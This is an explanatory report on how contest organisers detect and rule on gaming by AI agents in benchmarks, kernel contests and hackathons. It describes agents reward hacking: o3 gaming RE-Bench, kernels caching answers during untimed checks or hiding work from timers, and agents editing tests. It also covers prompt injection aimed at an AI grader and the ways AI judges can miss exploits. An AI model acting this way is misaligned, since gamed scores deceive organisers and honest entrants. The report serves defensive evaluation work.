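*Rounding* is a weak defence by itself. Blum and Hardt prove that the random vote still works if the rounding error is below 1/√*n*, which is 3.2 points for 1,000 labels, so rounding to whole percentages would not stop it. On an 89-task benchmark with one attempt per task, whole percentages would hide almost nothing, since each task is already worth 1.1 points. Rounding works better when the organiser also refuses to publish small improvements, as the Ladder does. For agents, withholding per-task results until the contest ends probably matters more than the number of decimal places.

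*Delaying scores* slows competitors who improve their entries step by step. It does nothing against the random vote, because an attacker can submit all the random lists in one batch and combine them when the scores arrive. An organiser can fix this by using a different part of the holdout for each batch, so that what competitors learn from one batch is useless in the next. Splitting 10,000 examples into five parts makes each public score about 2.2 times as noisy. If software can generate new levels, as in Procgen, the organiser can use a fresh set each time and avoid the added noise.

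A *private final round* is the most important of these protections. Competitors should choose one entry before they see any final scores, because counting the best of several would again reward lucky runs. The organiser should then rerun each agent several times and rank it by its average score. The final holdout must be large enough to separate the leaders, and the organiser shouldn't reuse it as a private test once its scores are public. If the holdout contains only a hundred or so tasks, the safest choice is to return no scores on it during the contest and give competitors separate practice tasks.

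## Reviewing entries and ruling on them

A private final round shows whether a score holds up on new tasks. An exploit of the verifier may also work on those tasks, so someone still has to check how the leading entries earned their points. Some of the best evidence on how to do this comes from contests to write *kernels*, small programs that carry out heavy calculations on a graphics chip. The verifier checks that each kernel's output is correct and measures how long the kernel takes to run, and the fastest correct kernel wins.

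Baslak and colleagues built a review system called KernelGuard and introduced it partway through three kernel contests for AMD chips. The contests appear to be the qualifying round, held in March and April 2026, of an event with $1.1 million in prizes that GPU MODE, a community of graphics-chip programmers, ran with AMD. The contests drew 182,798 submissions in 32 days, about 5,700 a day. At five minutes each, reading them all would have taken about 60 full-time reviewers. KernelGuard first applies fixed rules, then compares speeds with what the hardware can do, and then has an AI model investigate harder cases. The same order suits most contests, provided that people make the final decisions.

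### Collecting code, trajectories and logs

Terminal-Bench requires a trajectory for every passing attempt, so that a reviewer can see whether the agent downloaded a solution or edited a test. To catch cases like OB-1's encrypted solutions, the organiser also needs readable source code. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which presents 235 kernel problems from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports submissions that carried ready-made machine code disguised as text, so a reviewer could not have told from the source alone what those programs did.

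The organiser should then build the entry from source and run it, instead of accepting the entrant's figures. This exposes invented scores, and repeating the run exposes lucky ones, but neither check catches many exploits.

Publishing entries after a contest allows a second review, in which outsiders can test them with detectors that didn't exist during the contest. The platform described in *KernelBot* releases every submission when a contest ends, and *KernelBot Competition Data* is a downloadable collection of them.

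### Fixed rules

Some checks need no judgement, such as whether a test file has changed or whether a kernel entry contains a kernel. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a gate that rejects programs that define no kernel or hand the whole calculation to an existing library. A rejected program cannot count as an agent's best attempt, however fast it ran. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), software first checks whether a program can reach the kernel it contains, and an AI judge reads only the programs that pass.

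Fixed rules take almost no effort to apply and are the same for everyone, and reviewers can show an entrant which line broke them. But they catch only forms of gaming that somebody has already described, and a small rewrite may be enough to escape them. They can also forbid honest work. Lin and colleagues ban a technique for running several streams of work on the chip at once because agents had used it to hide work from the timer, although it is also a legitimate optimisation.

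When KernelGuard's AI judge is highly confident that it has found an exploit, KernelGuard turns the finding into a fixed rule, which makes later copies easier to catch. But a mistaken finding would then block every similar honest entry. The published *KernelGuard* software can compare its rules with entries that people have already reviewed, and an organiser should do this before any new rule takes effect. The software also has a default setting and a stricter one that flags more entries. It makes sense to block entries with the default setting and use the stricter one to choose entries for people to read.

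### Comparing results with physical limits

A program can't run faster than the chip can calculate or move data. Lin and colleagues estimate the shortest possible running time as

*T*<sub>min</sub> = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, gives the example of multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each, which takes about 137 billion operations. NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion operations of this type per second, so the calculation takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes less time, about 0.03 milliseconds. An entry timed at 0.1 milliseconds has therefore either skipped part of the calculation or been timed incorrectly.

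The limit can also be wrong. Lin and colleagues calculate theirs from the size of the input and not its contents, so an honest program that exploited repeated values in the data might beat it. They therefore treat a result faster than the limit as a reason to check both the entry and the limit.

Many exploits stay within the limit. If an honest kernel takes 0.4 milliseconds and a timing trick makes it look like 0.2, the example above gives no warning. GPU MODE (2026) investigated an entry from another contest that appeared 1.7 to 3.9 times as fast as it should have on three of four test cases. Investigators had to run the program under a profiler, a tool that records what the chip is doing, to find out whether the speedup was real. The entry exploited how the harness calculated the time.

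Contests that don't measure speed have less strict limits on what score is plausible. If 5% of the reference answers in a test are wrong, an honest entry should rarely score above 95%. A perfect score can also be a reason to investigate. In a contest that the platform AIcrowd ran with Meta, one entry had an accuracy of 1.00, and an entrant, tereka, asked in *Is there any leaked in public leaderboard?* whether the test data had leaked. An organiser replied that the high scores came from prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that an AI model will read. The instructions were presumably aimed at the model that graded the answers.

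The organisers were still discussing with Meta whether to change the rules, the software or both. They reserved the right to disqualify entries that clearly exploited a loophole or went against the spirit of the competition, and promised to check all code before naming winners. These measures protected the prizes, but until the check was done, other entrants were comparing themselves with a false score. Tereka asked for a clear rule and for checks during the first round, which would have been the better policy.

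### AI models as judges

An AI judge can read code and trajectories that no fixed rule covers. The judge's instructions in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* list known kinds of gaming and include a label for any new kind it finds. Some reviewers ask the judge more than once, as Shetty and Jain (2025) did in the GSO audit. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) had two models independently audit 453 winning kernels, all of which had passed hidden tests.

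*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared an AI judge with two simpler detectors. The researchers gave 154 hard programming problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Each problem was in a folder where the agent could read and edit the tests, and the researchers withheld up to ten further tests per problem. A person then reviewed the solutions that a detector had flagged. The first two rows below cover all three agents, and the last covers the 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code.

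| Detector | What it flagged | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld tests | 14 solutions that passed only the visible tests: 7 gamed, 3 partial and 4 honest | Some partial or gamed solutions that passed every test |
| Check for changed test files | One edit and five deletions, none of which raised a score | Answers written into the solution |
| GPT-5 as judge | 10 of 12 gamed solutions, and 3 others by mistake | 2 gamed solutions to problems with a faulty test |

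The partial solutions handled some inputs correctly and returned guesses for the rest. Of the four honest solutions that failed a withheld test, three were correct but too slow and one failed to handle an unusual case. An organiser who treated every such failure as cheating would have wrongly flagged these four along with seven gamed solutions.

The file check did worse than the table suggests. All six changes came from Gemini, whose solutions were correct anyway. In the five deletions, the agent removed the test files after its solution passed, apparently to tidy up. Changed files are a good reason to rerun an entry with clean tests, but they are weak evidence that its score is wrong.

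The judge was the best of the three detectors, and on the 145 problems with clear, correct tests, GPT-5 made only one mistake. But 12 gamed solutions are too few to measure its accuracy well, and the researchers assumed that most solutions nobody had flagged were honest. The programs were also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges did much worse on SWE-bench, where agents work in large code repositories.

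Adding a second judge helps less if both judges make the same mistakes. Several of the models that Gabor and colleagues tested as judges missed gaming on the same problem. They could not see the tests, so when an agent deliberately gave a wrong answer to match a faulty test, it looked like an honest error. Showing them the tests would probably have helped more than adding another judge.

A judge that reads one attempt at a time can also miss patterns across attempts, which Meerkat looks for. Because a judge reads text that the entrant wrote, it is open to the same prompt injection as the grader in the AIcrowd contest. Organizers should use fixed rules to check each entry for text addressed to a judge before the judge reads it. Withheld tests are not open to prompt injection, so they are worth keeping even where a judge is more accurate.

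### False accusations

When gaming is rare, most of the entries flagged by even an accurate judge will be honest. Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5 flagged 1% of honest solutions (its false positive rate) and that METR's detector flagged 4.6% of honest attempts on longer and more complex tasks. Both detectors missed about one gamed attempt in six. The table shows what share of flagged entries would be gamed at these error rates.

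| Share of all entries that are gamed | With 1% false positives | With 4.6% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 3.45% | 75% | 39% |
| 0.37% | 24% | 6% |

The lower two rates are the shares of hacked submissions that Baslak and colleagues found before and after they introduced KernelGuard. If a review system reduces gaming, each new accusation is less likely to be correct, and an organiser who trusted the judge at first may have to stop relying on it. The top row is closer to what a reviewer faces when checking a few suspicious entries at the top of the leaderboard. Automatic penalties are therefore hardest to defend for the bulk of entries, where organisers are most tempted to use them.

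*When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* describes a false accusation from the entrant's side. The entrant was writing a kernel for a METR challenge that used Claude to detect gaming, and changed one ordinary performance setting. The program gave correct results, and Claude wrote in its review that it was legitimate and that there was no evidence of gaming. The system still flagged the entry as reward hacking and kept it off the leaderboard, and the entrant filed a bug report.

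This is one case, told by the person affected, and the contradiction suggests a software fault more than a bad judgement. A person reading the review would have noticed it at once. The entrant also points out a less obvious harm, that competitors may avoid legitimate techniques because they look suspicious. The leaderboard would then reward looking legitimate more than being fast.

People make uncertain accusations too. *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (camel4.dev, 2026) describes BYUCTF, a hacking contest that prohibited AI. The organisers expected to ban five to seven of the top 25 teams, but they had to ban 65 before they had ten clean ones, and the final scoreboard came out days late. The most common offence apart from AI use was registering a second team to get around limits on guesses, which is fairly easy to establish. AI use was often hard to prove, and the organisers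 relied on their sense of what a person could have solved, so some of the banned teams may have been innocent. Most bans resulted from the actions of one member of the team, and the organisers did not publish the names.

### How much gaming KernelGuard prevented

The share of submissions that were hacked fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after Baslak and colleagues introduced KernelGuard. This ninefold fall is far too large to be chance, but it has several possible explanations.

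Entrants may have stopped gaming because it no longer worked, or they may have learned to hide it. Reviewers can count only the hacks they recognise, so the observed rate is the true rate multiplied by the share they catch. If they caught 90% throughout, the true rate fell from 3.8% to 0.4%. If entrants adapted and reviewers caught only 20% in the second period, the true rate fell only to 1.9%, about half its earlier level. If they caught 10%, it was 3.7% and hardly changed. A drop from 90% to 10% seems extreme, so some of the improvement is probably real. But an agent learns from each rejection which version failed, and it can keep rewriting its program until one gets through.

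An agent that has found an exploit may submit hundreds of variants, each counted as a hacked submission. If KernelGuard blocked the first one, the agent might give up on the exploit, and the number of hacked submissions would fall sharply even if just as many people were willing to game the contests. The two periods also came at different stages of the contests, when entrants may have been working differently.

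Running the final version of the detector on every submission from both periods would show whether its definition of a hack had changed, but not how many hacks it still misses. To estimate that, people would have to read a random sample of accepted submissions. If they read 300 and found no gaming, they could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of accepted submissions were gamed. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.37%, they would have to read about 800 and find no gaming.

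To measure deterrence, the organiser could randomly assign entrants to two groups. KernelGuard would reject hacks from the first group immediately, but silently record those from the second until the contest ended. Reviewers would then read samples from both groups without knowing which group each sample came from. The organiser would have to tell entrants about the arrangement in advance and remove the second group's gamed entries before awarding prizes.

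A winner needs only one successful exploit, so we also can't infer much about who won from the fall in the rate. As calculated earlier, removing 90% of gamed entries protects a field of 100 much better than a field of 1,000. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring output, even after every automated check.

### Parameter Golf

OpenAI had the same problem of scale in its 2026 contest Parameter Golf. Entrants trained a small language model to predict unseen text. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips. In eight weeks, more than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries, and the vast majority said they had used coding agents.

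Submissions were public, and many were small changes to a leading entry. This helped good ideas spread. But when an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied it and developed the same invalid idea further. Removing only the original would have left the entries built on it on the leaderboard.

At busy times, hundreds of submissions arrived in a day, more than the staff could read. OpenAI used Codex to build a triage bot that monitored new submissions and flagged some for people to review. Competitors made their own review tools, which seem to have helped less experienced entrants avoid common violations. OpenAI also reran every entry on the record leaderboard and checked that each had beaten the record that stood when its author submitted it. Limiting reruns to these entries makes sense, since reruns are expensive and only a small number of entries claimed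 a record.

The final audit shows how automated review can still go wrong. In the GitHub discussion *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows*, the maintainer cocohearts (2026) described using several Codex graders in parallel to scan 192 late submissions, then posted a draft of the new leaderboard. A competitor soon objected to one entry because its log listed 1,499 files of training data, whereas clean entries had 80. The higher count indicated a default setting that had put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training data. The submitter had described the entry as using the same data as an earlier, clean entry.

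The audit had already excluded another entry for the same overlap, so perhaps different graders read the two entries. The competitor found the problem from a log, which is why organisers should require logs as well as descriptions. The maintainer removed the entry. One of its descendants used an identical training script but had clean data according to its logs, and cocohearts eventually accepted it. Organisers need to trace copies of an invalid entry, but some copies may be valid.

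### Choosing a penalty

Terminal-Bench's maintainers treat cheating by an agent differently from cheating by its developer. If an agent games a task, for instance by finding the solution online, that attempt scores zero. If the developer cheats, the maintainers remove the whole entry and decide case by case whether the developer may resubmit. An AI judge reads every passing attempt, and submitters can challenge its findings. The maintainers also promised to release the judge so that developers could check their runs before uploading them, though a dishonest developer could use it to find ways of hiding cheating.

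Removing a whole entry can be the only way to correct a ranking accurately, whether or not reviewers want to punish the developer. If a developer has stored solutions inside the agent, nobody can tell which of its other passes also relied on stored solutions.

Giving a zero only to the attempts that were gamed is a weak deterrent. An agent that games a task it can't solve gains a point if the judge misses it, and otherwise gets the zero it would have got anyway. The developer loses only when the agent is caught gaming a task it could have solved, so the rule gives developers little reason to train or instruct their agents not to game. An organiser could add a threshold, such as removing any entry with violations in more than 2% of its attempts until the developer fixes the agent and reruns it.

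A case involving changed time limits was harder to rule on. In September 2025, OB-1's developer submitted an entry that seemed to take first place on the first version of Terminal-Bench. The maintainers then noticed that the developer had given the agent 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks normally allowed five. According to Terminal-Bench, this raised the limit on 75 tasks, lowered it on three and left two unchanged.

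The maintainers said they believed the developer had acted in good faith. They replaced the score with a footnote and asked for a new run. By the next day, OB-1 had resubmitted with the correct limits and was back in first place. The maintainers also clarified their documentation and made a checklist for approving entries. A later Terminal-Bench statement nevertheless lists the episode as cheating, alongside the encrypted solutions. That fits its definition, which doesn't depend on intent, but it groups a mistake the developer corrected within days with hidden answers. A clearer record would separate the effect on the score, which determines whether the score stands, from the evidence of intent, which determines whether the developer faces a further penalty.

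### Warning the agent

Announcing the penalty may influence agents as well as people. METR found that o3 gamed nearly every attempt at one RE-Bench task, which asks an agent to speed up a script that trains a model. In a small replication, an AI judge flagged all ten of o3's runs. Telling o3 that copying the finished model was not allowed made no difference. Adding a one-sentence warning that attempts to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced the flagged runs to three out of ten.

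If the warning had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in only about 1 in 300 such experiments. But the replication tried several prompts on one task with one model from 2025, and nobody had tested the judge extensively. When the prompt presented the task as an ordinary request from a colleague, o3 went back to gaming. The warning may have worked because o3 treated the task as a contest. If so, it would work well in contests but poorly for ordinary workplace tasks.

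A warning is easy to add, so an organiser may as well include one in the instructions. It should be the same for everyone, because scores aren't comparable if some entrants use it and others don't. It can't replace any of the checks. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* gives its agents similar guidance but does not count it as enforcement.

### Clever optimisation and gaming

Some entries are hard to classify even when everyone agrees on what they did. In July 2026, an entry took first place in a contest to speed up a standard matrix calculation, with a time of 1.2 milliseconds, about six times as fast as the runner-up. Twinkle, the AI agent that made the entry, explains in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* that the program stored its answers during an untimed check and looked them up once the timer was running. The answers were all correct. The organisers' ranking no longer includes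 the entry, and the competitor's best remaining one was in 27th place.

Twinkle argues that whether this was cheating depends on what the contest was for. If customers often send the same matrix twice, storing the answer is good engineering. But this contest was meant to time the calculation, and the other serious entrants' times included it. So the entry was gamed, although the same program would be legitimate in a contest for services that receive repeated requests. If every timed run had used new inputs, stored answers would not have helped and no ruling would have been needed.

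Parameter Golf made a similar distinction between uses of test-time training, in which a model keeps learning during the test. OpenAI accepted an entry that predicted a piece of text, was scored on it, and only then learned from it. According to a participant's notes in the cocohearts discussion, a maintainer had rejected an entry that learned first and predicted afterwards. The two programs may share nearly all their code, but the second has already trained on the text it is supposed to predict. OpenAI says the accepted entry was near the boundary and needed careful review.

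The choice of definition can change the measured rate of gaming. In Gabor and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 labelled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions as gamed, or 25.3% when partial solutions were included. A partial solution might be a sensible best effort from an agent that has run out of ideas and says so, but it misleads the user if the agent presents it as complete. Gabor and colleagues also note that treating special cases separately and calculating answers in advance are ordinary programming techniques.

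Reviewers can test an entry by asking whether someone using it for the contest's stated purpose would get the benefit that the score implies. A kernel that reuses a result within one calculation passes because its users would also save that time, but one that recognises the organiser's test matrices fails. This test only works if the stated purpose is specific enough. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on Huawei's AI chips, includes its defences against gaming in the specification. It forbids passing the task to an existing library routine but allows low-level building blocks inside an entrant's own kernel. Entrants can check that rule before writing any code, whereas a rule about "the spirit of the competition" lets whoever makes the ruling decide what is allowed.

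### Rules, appeals and rescoring

If organisers interpret an unclear rule after seeing the scores, they know which competitors each interpretation would help. This happened at the end of Parameter Golf, when one competitor opened an entry 11 minutes before the deadline with complete code but no results, and added the results afterwards. The written rules ranked entries by when competitors opened them and, according to this competitor, set no deadline for results. The maintainer first excluded the entry, then adopted a grace policy that allowed late results if the idea and code had been public before the deadline. The entry finished first on the final leaderboard.

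Another competitor, who had stopped a run when the deadline passed, objected because the author had opened six variants just before the deadline and closed all but one after seeing results. The objection had a sound statistical basis, since the best measured of six equally good variants will look about 1.3 standard errors too good on average. The author replied that the variants tested only a few changes that had already helped elsewhere, that some had closed because of doubts about the entry they were based on, and that no rule limited the number of entries. Both had a reasonable case, and a sentence in the original rules about late results would have prevented the dispute.

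Organisers can't list every exploit in advance, but the rules can state the purpose of the contest, what entrants must submit and by when, who rules on entries, what evidence they need, and which penalties apply. When a new kind of case comes up, someone who doesn't know which entry it concerns or where it ranks should first decide how to treat cases of that kind. A different person can then apply that decision to the entries.

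The organiser should show an accused entrant the exact lines of code or the part of the trajectory behind the finding, and allow time for a reply before announcing a ruling. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear any appeal. Competitors should also be able to challenge entries that the organiser has accepted, as in Parameter Golf, where the draft leaderboard was open to comment for two days. Competitors know the techniques and have a reason to look hard, but they also have a stake in the result, so the organiser should check their evidence independently.

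Schedules often don't include time for reviews and appeals. NVIDIA's *Blackwell NVFP4 Hackathon Terms and Conditions* set the entry deadline for 13 February 2026 and the announcement of winners for around 16 February. Three days may be enough to rerun a few finalists' entries, but hardly to investigate them and hear appeals. Organisers can avoid this time pressure by publishing provisional results and paying prizes later.

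Once a ruling is final, the organiser should search all the entries for the same exploit, not just the one reported. Where possible, the organiser should rerun the affected entries with the exploit blocked, since a score of zero may be too harsh. If a rerun isn't possible, the organiser can mark the score as disputed and leave it out of the ranking. The organiser should record each change on the leaderboard, with the date and the reason, so that anyone who relied on the old ranking can find out what happened.

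## Judging hackathons

The last disputes over Parameter Golf took days to settle, but hackathon judges may have to pick winners in an afternoon. What they need to check depends on the event. Some hackathons rank entries by an automated score, and others have a panel watch demonstrations. In some, entrants build environments, and the judges have to decide whether these would train or test an agent properly.

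### Events ranked by machine

The 2026 hackathon that GPU MODE ran with AMD lasted ten weeks. For the first month, individuals and teams of up to three competed on a public leaderboard to speed up three kernels. The top ten would each win $10,000 and go on to the finals, where the task was to make two complete language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, run faster on AMD's chips. Each model had a single prize, $350,000 for DeepSeek-R1 and $650,000 for Kimi K2.5.

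Gaming in such an event usually means making the timer show a speed that users wouldn't get, for example by storing answers during an untimed check. Changing the task for the finals gives some protection, since a trick that distorts the timing of one kernel may not work on a whole model. By then, though, the gamed entry has won $10,000 and taken an honest team's place in the finals. KernelGuard examined the code submitted to what appear to be the qualifiers. GPU MODE's event page leaves scoring to separate official rules and doesn't mention rerunning entries on unseen inputs.

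The incentive to cheat in the finals was large. Each of ten equally able finalists could expect $65,000 on average from the Kimi K2.5 prize, so an exploit that guaranteed first place would be worth another $585,000. AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026), an earlier announcement with different terms, had also offered $30,000 for second place and $20,000 for third. Adding prizes that small would have reduced the gain from cheating by only $5,000.

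Judges can't always rely on entrants to explain their own code. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes three prize-winning entries in a kernel contest with 245 submissions. AI agents wrote every line of the code, and the team members did not open the kernel source. A team working this way could win with an exploit and honestly deny knowing about it, though nothing suggests that these entries were gamed, and the team has published the code.

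ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* shows that a small event can rerun entries on unseen tasks. Entrants competed for a $7,500 prize pool and had about three weeks in 2025 to build agents for a set of interactive games. They practised on three public games. The hosts planned to run about ten of the top submissions on private games after the deadline and to base the final ranking only on those scores. They could also refuse to test an agent if they thought its developer had fitted it to the public games.

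The rules let each agent run for eight hours, and agents that used paid models had to cost less than $1,000 to run, so ten reruns could have cost up to $10,000, more than the prizes. The schedule left nine days between the deadline and the results.

### Demonstrations in front of a panel

A team can stage a demonstration by playing back a recorded result, programming the app to return a prepared answer, or having a person secretly do the agent's work. Staging becomes gaming when the team lets judges believe that the staged part works. The investigative journalism group Bellingcat (2022) allowed entrants in its hackathon to use made-up data if they were open about it, because there was little time to build everything, but warned that judges would struggle to assess a tool that was entirely a mock-up.

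Hackathon judges often have too little time to notice gamed entries. Devfolio's *Pushed to Prod with Anthropic, Elevation Capital and Mesa School of Business* describes an AI event where the organisers cut 81 submissions to five in almost an hour. Each submission got about 44 seconds if they considered them one at a time, and less than four minutes even if five people divided them up.

Reading code helps only if the scoring rules give enough weight to whether the project works. *Code for All* (2026) describes a hackathon in which three judges reviewed each team's code, video and documentation, and gave up to 20 points for each of five criteria: functionality, interface design, impact, the quality of the prompts given to AI tools, and readability. A barely working project with 5 points for functionality and 18 for each of the other criteria would score 77, beating a sound project with 15 for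 each criterion, which would score 75. An organiser can avoid this by requiring projects to pass a basic test of whether they work before anyone scores their design.

HACC, a hackathon run by the State of Hawaii, has a separate technical review in which two judges score each submission. Teams whose projects require a login must give the judges access, so the judges can try inputs that the team didn't choose. Trying such inputs is probably the easiest defence against a staged demonstration.

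Adding more judges is less reliable, because the same demonstration may mislead them all. Agreement between judges is also a poor guide to whether they are right. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) compared four AI judges on 517 attempts at coding tasks. The most accurate judge, DeepSeek, agreed least with the others, though the differences in agreement were within the margin of error. Combining the four judges gave an accuracy of 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for the average judge and 0.92 for DeepSeek alone.

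Subjective qualities are even harder to judge. *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (2025) had two people with experience of judging hackathons and several language models rate the novelty and usefulness of 30 projects. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa reached 0.42 between one of the people and the model Llama, and 0.59 between two of the models rating novelty. The paper recommends using models to assist human raters, not as their equals.

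No published audit appears to give a gaming rate for panel-judged hackathons. Rates from kernel contests are not a substitute, because they count exploits in thousands of automated submissions. Staging a demonstration takes a different kind of effort and carries a different chance of being caught.

### Whether projects survive

Researchers know more about what happens to hackathon projects afterwards. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) includes an analysis of 73 North American hackathons on Devpost, a site where teams post their projects. Only 11.5% of all projects, and 21.2% of those that linked to a public GitHub repository, had any changes to their code on GitHub after the event. These figures imply that only about 54% of projects had such a link, so outsiders couldn't have inspected the code of the rest on GitHub.

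The share of projects that continued varied widely, from none at eight of the hackathons to 32.4% at Purdue University's. These figures probably underestimate survival, since teams may have continued in private. They also don't separate winners from other entrants, so they can't show whether judges picked the projects that lasted.

*The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (2021) traced code from 22,183 Devpost projects through a database of open-source software and found 1,368,419 other projects that had reused it. Reuse doesn't show that the judges were right about a project as a whole, because people can reuse one handy file from a project that never worked.

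Abandonment is weak evidence too, because a good project may stop when its team came to learn or to meet people. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020), a planning guide, notes that most participants may not want to continue their project.

A different study could test the judges directly. After a hackathon, somebody who hadn't seen the judges' scores could run every project on the same kind of new inputs, then compare the results with the scores. With 80 projects, the study would have roughly a three in four chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the two. The runs should take place within a week or two of the hackathon, because a project that worked on the day may fail when an outside service changes.

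### Environments as entries

When the entries are reinforcement learning environments, evidence that looks objective can mislead judges. OpenEnv is an open-source framework for building such environments. At the OpenEnv hackathon in San Francisco on 7 and 8 March 2026, teams of up to three had to build one from scratch and show a short script that trained a model in it. The main prizes were $15,000, $9,000 and $6,000, and sponsors offered further prizes of $10,000.

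Judges gave 40% of the marks for the environment's originality and challenge, 30% for storytelling, 20% for evidence that training raised the reward, and 10% for the design of the reward and training process. Teams pitched for about three minutes and answered questions for one or two. The best six then pitched and answered questions again on stage. The guide required public code and said that organisers would check that teams had built everything during the event. The guide didn't mention running the environments on unseen tasks or reading trajectories.

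A rising reward curve shows that a model learned to satisfy the verifier, which may be faulty. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) demonstrates this with a flaw planted on purpose. A small model had to write short texts that met requirements such as using exactly five sentences. Its reward was

*R* = (1 − *w*)*V* + *wH*

where *V* is the score for meeting the stated requirements, *H* is 1 if the text contains a secret word such as "silver" and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the weight of the secret bonus. Nobody told the model about the word.

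*V* stayed near zero when the model had to meet every requirement to earn any of it. The model still learned to use the secret word, which appeared in half its texts after 38 training steps. If *w* had been 0.3, the reward would have climbed towards 0.3 while the model got no better at the task. A judge who saw only the reward curve would have counted this as successful training.

One sponsor's brief in San Francisco made this risk worse. The data company Mercor asked for an environment where leading models earn higher rewards as they produce more text, and a verifier that scored longer answers higher would meet that request.

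The team that won Mercor's prize built an environment for training models to write faster kernels, and there is no sign of gaming. *Small Collab Leads to Big Win at 2026 OpenEnv Hackathon San Francisco* (Destefano, 2026) reports that the model's behaviour changed measurably over five rounds of training, but a positive reward was still a future goal. The team was open about this. The prize recognised a promising design, which is reasonable for a hackathon, but it doesn't prove to buyers that the environment works.

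The Indian edition, organised by Scaler with Meta and Hugging Face, planned more checks. Its page said that 3,000 of 20,000 teams would advance from the first round, and Electronics For You's *OpenEnv Hackathon Targets AI Developers* put the prizes at $30,000. Akshaykumarbm, in *Meta OpenEnv Hackathon*, posted a copy of the first-round rules, which had three stages:

1. Software checks that the environment runs, that it has at least three tasks, and that the team's reported baseline scores can be reproduced.
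2. The organisers rerun the team's baseline agent, run the same open model in every environment, and check that scores vary.
3. Engineers from Meta and Hugging Face review the top submissions, including for exploits.

Running the same outside model in every environment makes it harder for a team to rely on an agent fitted to its own. The variance check catches a verifier that always returns the same score, but it would miss one that rewards long answers. The engineers' search for exploits is therefore the most important stage, but it covers only the top submissions.

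In Berkeley's AgentBeats competition, some entrants built the benchmarks used to rank others. According to Berkeley RDI's *Announcing*, the research centre offered more than $1 million in prizes and resources. Entrants first built benchmarks, each run by a judge agent that set tasks and scored other agents. In a later phase, entrants built agents to compete on selected benchmarks. *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five-month competition drew 298 judge agents and 467 agents to be tested.

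The benchmarks' judges were experienced, and some had contributed to well-known benchmarks such as τ²-Bench and CyberGym. A loophole they missed could still decide who won the next phase. The last round required each agent to run on at least five benchmarks from three categories (Berkeley RDI, *Agentic AI Weekly*, 2026), which limits what an agent can gain from one faulty verifier. But the choices included SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and agents had found answers to both online.

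The organisers wanted agents without lookup tables or code written for particular benchmarks. Enforcing this means reading the agents' code, but the announcement doesn't mention who would do so, or any rerun on withheld tasks. Liu and colleagues found that their system's scores matched public results for coding agents. This supports the system's accuracy but does little to rule out gaming, since the same exploit could raise both sets of scores.

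### A check that fits into two days

An organiser can't investigate every entry in a weekend, but can investigate ten finalists. At the deadline, the organiser should save a copy of each finalist's code, instructions and environment, and check only that copy.

**Judges should rerun each finalist on withheld tasks.** Twenty new tasks are enough to expose an agent that looks up stored answers, but too few to reliably rank agents with similar scores. An honest agent that solves 60% of tasks can score 30 percentage points higher on one set of 20 than on another through luck. If the entry is a demonstration, a judge can type in a new request. If the entries are environments, judges can run the same outside agent in each one, then submit a correct answer, an empty answer and a plausible wrong answer to its verifier.

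If a team shows a reward curve, the organiser can repeat a short training run and score the results with a second verifier that wasn't used in training. Prime Intellect's experiment took 30 minutes and cost $0.64, although larger models and longer tasks would cost more. A clean result doesn't prove that the verifier is sound. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI found it harder than expected to get models to game coding problems through reinforcement learning.

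**Judges should read six trajectories per finalist.** If an agent uses an exploit in half its trajectories, a random sample of six has a 98% chance of including at least one case. If it uses the exploit in a tenth of them, the chance falls to 47%, and judges would need to read 29 to raise it to 95%. They should therefore include some of the highest-scoring trajectories. For entries that are environments, they should read trajectories from the end of training, when an exploit may have become more common. In one of Prime Intellect's experiments, a secret word appeared in 0.16% of texts at the start and 47.7% after 100 steps.

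**Other teams can attack each environment.** Teams that missed the final have time to spare and less reason than a finalist to invent a fault. The organiser could give two teams 90 minutes on each environment and pay a small reward for any wrong answer that earns full marks, provided a judge can reproduce it. Because teams differ in skill, also running the same AI attacker against every environment would be fairer. A loophole in a submitted environment is usually an honest mistake, so it should lower the verifier's quality score. Disqualification makes sense only if the team knew about the loophole and hid it.

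The times in this table are assumptions, not measurements.

| Work | Judge time | Hours for ten finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Start the rerun and compare scores | 15 minutes each | 2.5 |
| Read the verifier, start-up files and agent instructions | 20 minutes each | 3.3 |
| Read six trajectories | 30 minutes each | 5.0 |
| Reproduce the attackers' findings | 15 minutes each | 2.5 |
| Hear the team's reply and rule | 10 minutes each | 1.7 |
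| Second judge rechecks three disputed cases | 30 minutes per case | 1.5 |
| **Total** | | **16.5** |

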